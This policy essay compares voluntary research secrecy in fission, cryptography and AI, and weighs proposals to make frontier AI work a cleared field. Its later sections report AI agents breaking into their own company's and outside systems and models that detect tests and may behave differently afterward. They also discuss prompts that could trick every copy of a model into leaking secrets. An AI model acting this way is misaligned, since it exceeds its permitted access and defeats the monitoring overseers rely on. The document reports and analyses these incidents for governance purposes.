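The silence was also a clue that secret work was under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it.

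### What changed between 1939 and 1940

The war was the main reason physicists accepted voluntary secrecy. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier. By then, German troops were pursuing the defeated French army. The war had also stopped Joliot's team in Paris from publishing openly, so American physicists no longer had to fear that the French would publish first.

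The field was small too. Turner's review of the subject, published in January 1940, covered about 100 papers from the first year after the discovery of fission. Because there were so few journals, Breit needed the agreement of only a handful of editors rather than every physicist. The arrangement also meant that someone else checked whether work by authors like McMillan and Abelson was dangerous. Breit also wrote on behalf of a respected national body, whereas the appeal to the French had come from Szilard and his friends.

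Credit probably mattered less than it seems, because Szilard's 1939 plan had also protected it. Silence was still harder on young physicists than on famous ones. In 1940, Szilard suggested extra pay for physicists who were not yet well known, in return for not publishing. The government's committee did not act on the idea.

Voluntary censorship can fail even in wartime. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) compares several American schemes. A World War I scheme for newspapers was largely ineffective because publications outside it printed the information it covered. In World War II the press generally complied with a narrow code that listed specific kinds of military information. Breit's committee had a similarly narrow subject, which its members knew well, and it had to work without the Army for only about two years.

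### Cryptography in the 1970s and 1980s

Cryptography, the science of making codes, had even fewer researchers. Until the 1970s it was largely a government monopoly in the United States. The National Security Agency (NSA), which reads foreign communications and protects American ones, worried that published research would help other countries strengthen their own codes or attack American codes.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the ideas behind modern commercial encryption. They had used no secret material, but Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports that, according to an internal NSA history, the agency regarded their technique as classified. In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's work. Without mentioning his employer, he warned that such papers might break the law on arms exports. A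 Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative.

In October 1977, Hellman and two students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at a conference. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but advised against letting the students speak, because the university might find it harder to justify paying the students' legal costs. The students stood on the stage while Hellman read their papers. The government took no action.

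Around the same time, the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret. It threatened him with two years in prison but withdrew the order after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act, but the agency's history calls that bill "dead on arrival". Inman then turned to voluntary review.

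*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Mitchel Wallerstein, 1982) describes the Public Cryptography Study Group, which the American Council on Education set up in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed a trial in which authors could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would quickly suggest any changes and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser, but authors and journals could ignore the outcome.

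Davida, the only member to dissent, opposed any restraint. He argued that nobody could easily separate basic research from knowledge about actual code systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

### How far cryptographers complied

By 1982 authors had sent in about 46 papers. The NSA thought two of them affected national security and resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce still concludes that the scheme had failed and repeats the writer James Bamford's judgment that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it.

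Both accounts could be fair. Cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year. If the scheme had been running for one to two years, the NSA had seen at least a quarter of the papers, and perhaps half or more. That is quite good for a voluntary scheme, but it leaves a large gap if a single paper can do the damage. The two problem papers are also no guide to what was in the papers the NSA did not see, since authors who refused to take part may have done different work. The NSA worried about missing a "blockbuster" paper, and expected the risk to grow as more people entered the field.

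Some authors also sent their papers to the NSA but did not wait for permission before sharing them with others. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, routinely sent its cryptography papers to the agency and to other experts at the same time.

A paper by Merkle, who had moved to Xerox, showed how easily people could get around the scheme. Markoff (1989), in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, reports that Xerox did not publish it after the NSA objected, though the company insisted this was a business decision. Merkle had already shown the paper to several colleagues, one of whom gave it to John Gilmore, a computer consultant. Gilmore sent it to more than 8,000 computer sites around the world. In his post, Gilmore (1989) argued that the NSA had no legal power to stop people who followed the published rules. He could not face criminal charges, and Xerox did not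 sue. Merkle said he disagreed with what Gilmore had done.

That year, the NSA said it approved about 93 percent of the papers it received. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the review process lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for encryption multiplied.

A small field was not enough to ensure voluntary silence. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and an agency able to judge their papers. But many of the researchers did not agree that their work was dangerous, and they had good reasons. Hellman argued in 1977 that businesses and private citizens would need strong encryption as computers spread. Inman later said the harm to intelligence gathering had been smaller than he feared. He also told Corrigan-Gibbs he would want to know, if he faced the decision today, how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies. In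 this case, fuller compliance might have done more harm than good.

### GPT-2

The best-known attempt at restraint in AI began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it first released only a version about a twelfth the size. It planned to watch for misuse and release larger versions in stages. Many researchers objected that the danger was exaggerated, that the company wanted publicity, or that outsiders could not check its results.

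OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model's weights, the training data and the training code, but its paper described the method in enough detail for others to build similar models. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a model of the same size and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. He still doubted that the model was very dangerous, but thought researchers should get used to holding back before they built one that was. His copy was also weaker than the original.

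In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had released a full-size model. Within days, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released one. They estimated that training it would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, and argued that anyone who wanted to misuse such a model could already make one. OpenAI released its own full version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

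Several groups kept quiet for months without any law or penalty forcing them to, though some may have had other reasons, such as a lack of time or a disappointing model. The delay lasted about six months, when one team disagreed and ended it. This was a partial success for OpenAI, which had wanted only a delay. But a description of the method was already public, so anyone with enough money could end the delay.

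OpenAI gave a different explanation for its secrecy in March 2023. It left GPT-4's size, training data and training method out of its report on the model, citing both safety and "the competitive landscape".

### Where AI researchers publish now

An AI version of Breit's committee would have to monitor far more publication outlets. Stanford HAI counted about 124,000 AI papers in journals in 2024, 62,000 at conferences and 63,000 in repositories. Most of the repository papers are on preprint servers, where researchers post papers before or without peer review. Moderators check that a paper belongs on the server but don't investigate whether its methods are dangerous. Even if they did, an author could post the same method on a personal website or a code-sharing site. GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, hosts about 5.6 million AI projects.

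AI conferences have introduced ethics reviews, but these come too late to keep a method secret. NeurIPS, the largest conference tracked by Stanford HAI, first asked authors to discuss their work's social effects in 2020. That year, its organizers sent ethics specialists a small number of papers that reviewers had flagged, and rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. The conference now has a code of ethics and a checklist on which authors report, among other things, what safeguards accompany a model with a high risk of misuse. Rejection can harm an author's career, so authors have some incentive to follow the rules. But many post their papers online before reviewers see them, and can leave them there if the conference rejects them.

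Companies can stop a paper before anyone outside sees it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Generative AI papers that the company considered strategic faced a six-month embargo, and researchers had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth releasing. One researcher said the company had stopped work that made its Gemini model look worse than competitors' models, and had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear of seeming hostile. Someone close to the company said it did not block papers on security flaws. Later that year The Information reported that Meta, long one of the most open companies, had added another review before its researchers could publish.

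### What the citation figures can show

Companies' share of the most influential AI research appears to have fallen. Industry produced 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2021, 19 from 2022 and six from 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The timing fits the move toward secrecy, but the decline has several other possible explanations.

- Papers keep gaining citations for years, so the list for 2024 may still change.
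- The figure apparently leaves out papers that companies wrote with universities. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, one more than the total for all of industry. If companies did more joint work, their count would fall even if they published just as much.
- The list always has 100 places. Companies could publish as much as before and still lose places to other researchers.
- Companies might publish equally important work in product reports that other researchers cite less or that the database misses.

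Even a real fall in company publishing would not be enough to establish its cause. Managers might be hiding methods, or might have moved researchers from writing papers to building products. The number of models released without training code is better evidence of secrecy because it directly measures what companies withhold.

### Comparing the cases

| | Fission, spring 1939 | Fission, from mid-1940 | Cryptography, 1980s | AI, 2020s |
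|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Few; two groups ran the key experiment | Few, in American laboratories | A few dozen | Hundreds of thousands |
| Papers a year | About 100 | Almost none after review began | Fewer than 100 at the start | About 258,000 |
| Publishing channels | A few journals in several countries | A few American journals | Journals, conferences and, later, computer networks | Journals, conferences, preprint servers, code sites and blogs |
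| Agreement on the danger | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Cost of silence | Credit and research funding | Delayed credit | Credit, and slower progress on useful encryption | Credit for academics, much less for company staff |
| Result | Failed after one refusal | Nearly complete silence | Partial compliance for about a decade | A few delays; companies withhold methods for their own reasons |

The fission and cryptography communities were both small, so size cannot explain why the fission researchers kept quiet and the cryptographers did not. Agreement on the danger is a better explanation. It also explains why the physicists went from publishing their results to withholding them between 1939 and 1940, when their number hardly changed.

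The size of the AI workforce still matters, because it is harder for hundreds of thousands of people in competing countries to agree. Even if most of them did, no small group of editors could catch the papers from researchers who disagreed or had failed to notice a danger.

### What companies' self-interest can replace

Szilard wanted to pay young physicists for the credit they gave up. AI companies now do this on a large scale. A researcher who can't publish a training method may earn far more than a professor who can. Companies profit from the silence, so they don't need to agree that a method is dangerous before they withhold it. For methods that save money or improve a product, self-interest has done more to maintain secrecy than voluntary norms did with GPT-2.

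Voluntary secrecy also works for the weights of models that companies sell access to, but it fails when a company gains more from openness, as Meta did when it released Llama 2 to attract developers. Rivals can also still learn what is possible from products on sale.

More importantly, commercial value and danger are different things. A company will closely guard a cheaper way to train a translation model, even though the method may be harmless. A simple way to remove a model's safeguards may be dangerous but worth little to competitors, and an academic who discovers it can build a reputation by publishing it. Companies also have a self-interested reason to hide faults in their own models, even though the public may need to know about those faults.

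Computer security has a voluntary norm that works fairly well for dangerous knowledge with little commercial value. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days. The researcher still gets credit, and the maker has time to fix the flaw. AI researchers can do the same with a weakness in a particular company's model, as long as the company can fix it, but not with a dangerous training method, because nobody could fix the problem before the paper comes out.

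## Proposals to make frontier AI research a cleared community

Since no small group of editors can control what AI researchers publish, several groups have proposed binding rules for the researchers or their employers.

### Whom the proposals would bind

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most sweeping proposal, in Situational Awareness (2024). He wanted all research staff at the leading American companies to work in SCIFs, the sealed facilities where the government handles its most sensitive secrets. Staff would need clearances, take regular integrity tests and have "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". He thought only the government could run such a system, because companies can't threaten leakers with prison and have little experience of fighting foreign intelligence services.

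Aschenbrenner also explained why companies would not do this on their own. If strict security slows one company's research by 10 percent, its competitors overtake it. If all American companies accept the same delay, none of them falls behind the others, and the country keeps more of its lead over China.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much would leak otherwise. Suppose the American lead grows only through methods that stay secret. A 10 percent slowdown is then worthwhile if more than 10 percent of new methods are leaking and the new security stops every leak. If it stops only half the leaks, more than about 18 percent of new methods must be leaking. Nobody has measured the share that leaks.

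A more detailed plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in 2025. SL5 is Security Level 5, the highest in RAND's 2024 study of model weights. The group assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as a first draft in March, is meant to let companies adopt this level of protection by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though this doesn't commit either company to following the standard.

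The draft sorts every job at a company into five sensitivity levels. All employees fill out a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire, and the obligations increase with each level.

| Level | Added obligations | Vetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Sign a confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring | Questionnaire and basic checks, repeated every 18 months at level 1 |
| 3 | Report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs | Deeper checks |
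| 4 | Get a second person's approval for critical operations and give notice of travel | Interviews with the employee and references |
| 5 | Follow special rules for handling weights and accept restrictions after leaving | The same interviews, with checks repeated every 13 months |

Level 5 is for the people who look after the model weights. Sella Nevo of RAND told AI Frontiers in 2025 that SL5 rules would affect only small groups working directly on frontier models. The draft could affect many more people, because it puts every access point to the protected research network inside secure areas that only level 5 staff may enter without an escort. A company that did most of its research on that network would have to clear many researchers to level 5 or escort them all day.

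Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting may be inadequate against the attackers they consider, and ask whether companies need government contracts or a new law. The restrictions on former employees could also be weak in California, which doesn't enforce most non-competes.

Other proposals regulate companies and leave them to control their staff. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, another RAND study, compared seven sets of US security rules, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. They found that such rules work less well when the regulator lacks authority or expertise, the requirements are poor, nobody checks compliance properly, or the penalties are weak. They then outlined four options for AI:

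- Congress could require security standards for every developer of high-risk general-purpose models. A new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect companies, try to break into their systems, and suspend operations if necessary.
- The government could set standards only for companies that sell AI to federal agencies.
- The industry could certify companies that volunteer to follow shared standards.
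- Companies could regulate themselves, with government help on matters such as threat intelligence and vetting.

Mitch and colleagues expect the law to give the most security and impose the greatest burden. Under the option for federal suppliers, a company that finds the rules too strict can avoid them by no longer selling to the government. That might be acceptable for a small supplier but not for a company with one of the world's most capable models.

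### Checking a ban on research

Aschenbrenner wanted American companies to continue their research in secret, whereas Scher's 2026 catalog lists 28 ways for governments to check that nobody is breaking an international ban on dangerous AI research. The ban would apply to companies, universities and individuals in every country that signed. Scher leaves open which research it should cover.

One method on the list is pre-publication review, which would require companies and researchers whose work is close to the banned kind to send their results to inspectors before publishing. Software could screen most papers and pass the doubtful ones to human reviewers. Researchers in the sensitive areas could no longer share code publicly as they work. Review would mainly catch people who break the rules by accident or want to publish, because someone running a secret project would not submit a paper.

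Inspectors could also work full-time inside the companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. An inspector at an AI company could attend meetings and examine experiments, and would be much harder to mislead than one who visited twice a year.

Interviews would help inspectors find work that left few records. Inspectors would ask researchers what they had done since the ban took effect, and could compare answers from people on the same team. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. Scher suggests letting a researcher's own country oversee the interview to prevent abuse, but a government running a secret project could use that role to intimidate its researchers.

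Finally, governments could pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission protects the identity of people who report financial crimes and gives them 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects as a result. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI scheme would need another source of money, because a secret government laboratory is unlikely to pay fines. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which might matter more than money to someone in an authoritarian country.

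These checks partly conflict with secrecy. An inspector who understands a company's training code knows its secrets, and may work for a foreign government. Scher proposes reducing this problem by having an AI system review the code and report only possible violations to inspectors. The inspectors would then need proof that the company was giving the system all its code and hadn't found a way to make it miss violations.

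| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Why they would comply |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | All research staff at leading American companies | Federal law, including prison |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Staff at companies that adopt the standard | Employment contracts |
| Mitch and colleagues, strictest option | American developers of high-risk models | Inspections, penalties and suspension |
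| Scher | Companies and researchers in every country that signs | National laws and international inspections |

### Whether clearing the field is feasible

The number of people is not a serious obstacle. Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of relevant researchers worldwide. If 40,000 of them needed US clearances, they would equal about 1 percent of the people eligible for one in the late 2010s. The most thorough federal investigations have cost roughly $5,500 each, so investigating all 40,000 would cost around $220 million, about as much as developing one leading AI model.

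A government would also know where to start, because only a few companies can train the most capable models, and they need huge data centers that are difficult to hide. Scher proposes checking the code that runs in those data centers for new methods. Anyone who secretly discovered or stole a method would then risk getting caught when they tried to use it on a large scale.

Small experiments are much harder to control. Scher notes that about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight chips fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small.

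The finding comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which identified 36 innovations in the two models. For each one, Barnett looked up the original paper and estimated how much computing its experiments had used and how powerful the hardware was. The transformer, for example, came from experiments on one machine with eight chips much weaker than H100s.

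This is strong evidence that outsiders can discover important methods, but it has several limits.

- Barnett could count only the experiments that researchers reported. They may have used much more computing power on failed attempts, or later to test whether an idea worked at scale.
- The sample leaves out the unpublished methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those are the secrets a clearance system would protect.
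- Half of the innovations may account for much more or less than half of the progress. Scher cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important ones depends on the scale of training.
- The hardware behind new innovations became about twice as powerful each year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will come from a group of about 1,000 H100s, which is much easier to find than eight.

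But researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully. Barnett therefore thinks that the figures may overstate how much computing power an innovation requires, and that limits on computing power alone would not dramatically slow the discovery of new methods.

The eight-chip finding is a much stronger objection to a ban on research than to better security at companies. A clearance system could still help a company stay ahead even if outsiders eventually discovered half its methods. But a government that wants to prevent anyone from using a dangerous method fails if even one outsider discovers it.

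Researchers could also leave the country. Just Security warns that heavy restrictions on foreign staff would push talent abroad, and notes that China's Qiming program recruits AI researchers, including people with no previous ties to China. Americans who dislike constant monitoring could move to London or Toronto.

Suppose a company requires clearances for 500 researchers who know its methods, and 5 percent of them refuse and take jobs abroad. That puts 25 people who know the methods in foreign companies. At the rate of spying at Los Alamos, the original 500 would average 0.8 leaks over two years. Most of the 25 might keep quiet about specific methods, but the company could easily lose more knowledge through the new rule than through the spies it was meant to stop. It could reduce this risk by requiring clearances first for new projects, so that people who refused would know only the older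 methods.

A US clearance law would not bind Chinese laboratories either, and Barnett thinks China already has enough chips for this kind of research, despite US export controls. Scher's proposal avoids the problem only if China signs the agreement and lets inspectors in.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher compared a secret US national project with an international halt. They thought the national project would keep dangerous AI from terrorists fairly well, but rated its risks of war, authoritarian control and loss of control of the AI as high. They preferred the halt, though they admitted it would be difficult to arrange. These ratings are judgments, and someone who thinks China would cheat on any agreement could reasonably prefer the national project.

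### How nuclear secrecy hid the plutonium injections

Cleared communities can also use secrecy to hide their mistakes. Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then the Atomic Energy Commission injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients. They wanted to learn how much the body retained so they could set safety limits for plutonium workers. Almost none of the patients knew what the doctors had given them.

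At first secrecy had a military reason, because the existence of plutonium was secret. That reason disappeared after the war, but in April 1947 a Commission official ordered staff to keep documents on human experiments classified if releasing them might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

Some information came out in the 1970s and 1980s, but it got little attention until November 1993, when the reporter Eileen Welsome identified several of the patients in the *Albuquerque Tribune*. President Clinton appointed an advisory committee, which concluded in 1995 that officials had kept some records secret to avoid embarrassment and legal claims. The next year, the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 people whom doctors had injected with plutonium or uranium.

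Secrecy prevented other doctors from objecting and most patients from suing while they were alive. But openness would not necessarily have stopped the experiments, because outsiders who knew about them might not have objected. The doctors who ran the Tuskegee syphilis study published results in medical journals for decades before a whistleblower got it stopped.

AI companies have similar reasons to hide their mistakes. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had broken into parts of its own research systems, and it later described the incident publicly. If AI research had been classified, officials could have kept the incident secret because it revealed weaknesses in the company's defenses. They might have been right to withhold some of the technical details, but the public would not have learned that the incident had happened.

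### Public warnings by AI staff

Much of what the public knows about safety problems at AI companies comes from people who worked there. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, even though this put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. The company backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

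Jacob Coxon's resignation attracted far more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the post in which he announced on September 8, 2026, that he was leaving the industry: "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought their safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide by themselves whether to build AI that can improve itself.

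The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Around the same time, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also warned about automated AI research and hoped for a slowdown. Both men spoke while still employed at their companies.

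*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and that OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so and paused training of its most capable models. It also reports that Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. It is unclear how much of this Coxon caused, because several companies were also disclosing that their AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests.

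Coxon's post did not reveal a training method, so a ban on sharing technical secrets would not have covered it. But a cleared researcher might have to submit a similar warning for review before publishing it, as CIA officers do. Officials could delay the warning, or they could remove evidence such as the results of a secret test and leave readers with only the researcher's opinion.

### Protected ways to report a danger

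Supporters of clearances can reply that a researcher could report a danger without making it public, by going to an inspector general or a congressional committee whose members and staff may see the secrets. People in nuclear work and the intelligence agencies already have such channels, and since 2012 a presidential directive has forbidden officials to revoke someone's clearance as punishment for using them.

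That protection matters because a researcher who lost a clearance under a national system could not simply move to a competitor. Courts also seldom review the reasons for a clearance decision, so the researcher would depend heavily on the inspector general.

Existing channels for raising concerns don't always work well. Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer for a contractor at Hanford, warned in 2010 that a plant for treating nuclear waste had serious design problems. The contractor removed him from the project. He sued, and in 2015 the contractor paid him $4.1 million to settle without admitting fault, but few people would want to spend five years in court.

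AI staff currently have weaker whistleblower protection than many nuclear workers. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers people who report a "substantial and specific danger", but only if they work for the government. Laws for private employees mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and building a dangerous AI model may be legal. California's SB 53 covers some safety reports by AI staff, but the danger has to be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

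Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the federal standard to AI companies. Employees could report a danger inside the company or to the government without first showing that anyone had broken the law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and extended them to contractors. As of August, neither version had become law.

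Congress could pass these protections even if it never creates a clearance system, but creating one without them would be unwise. Mitch and colleagues include whistleblower protection in their strictest option, and Scher considers whistleblowers one of the best ways to detect secret projects. Good channels for whistleblowers would therefore help enforce the rules as well as expose mistakes.

Even so, a confidential channel would not have met Coxon's main objection, that the decision to build such systems belonged to more people than the companies' leaders. A secret report would have brought in only a few officials, and those officials may also disagree with the warning. Lau and colleagues note that President Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month, before he signed the safety accord with company executives. A clearance law should therefore let researchers publish their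 general concerns and limit review to specific technical details, with a short deadline and a right of appeal.

### When AI systems do the research

All of these proposals rely at least partly on controlling people. AI companies are trying to make people less important to their research, and OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on its progress.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 workdays of AI labor for each workday of human labor. Until June, it had used less AI labor than human labor. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

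The agents improved further in the autumn. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of research tasks they completed without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

AI agents' success rates varied by task, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that humans are still central to AI development. In September the company also said that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the longer tasks that succeeded between February and July.

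If AI agents take over most of this work, a company could share its methods with far fewer people. At the Los Alamos rate, reducing the group from 500 people to 50 would cut the risk of a leak within two years from 55 percent to about 8 percent. A group of 50 would also be much easier to vet thoroughly.

But companies may not reduce their research staff. OpenAI's researchers have used the agents to write more code and run more experiments, and in March the company was planning to nearly double its total workforce. A company racing its competitors may prefer to have 500 people directing agents.

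The agents also need access to the secrets they work on. A thief who copied the weights of a model that could do AI research could run as many copies of it as their computing power allowed. If the company had trained the model on its own methods, the thief might get those too. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that he worried most about China stealing such a model. Thiergart and colleagues designed the SL5 standard mainly for companies that are close to automating their research.

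A company can run the same AI model through thousands of tests and record everything the model does, which would be impossible or illegal with a person. Scher expects this kind of monitoring to raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people would. However, some models can detect when they are being tested, so a model that behaves well in a test may not do so afterward.

Copies of a model also share its faults, so a message that tricks one copy into revealing a secret will probably trick all of them. Among 1,000 employees, by contrast, one may be willing to leak while the other 999 are loyal. The leak formula works badly for AI agents because it treats each holder of a secret as independent. Thiergart and colleagues count disloyal or hijacked AI models as a kind of insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures specifically against this threat.

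OpenAI has already had to restrict its own agents. After the break-in it discovered in July, the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it moved its Astra model into more secure research environments because early tests suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The next week, researchers used 59 percent less computing power for Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI tracked, but increased use for other models offset about 85 percent of that drop. Strict rules for one model can therefore shift research to less protected models instead of stopping it.

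Automation would weaken a ban on research even more than it would weaken company secrecy. A secret project now needs both skilled people and computing power, so inspectors can look for researchers who have disappeared from public work or taken unexplained jobs. Scher points out that once AI systems can do the research, the project needs only the computing power. Governments would then have to track chips and model weights, because they could no longer identify everyone capable of the work by clearing human experts.
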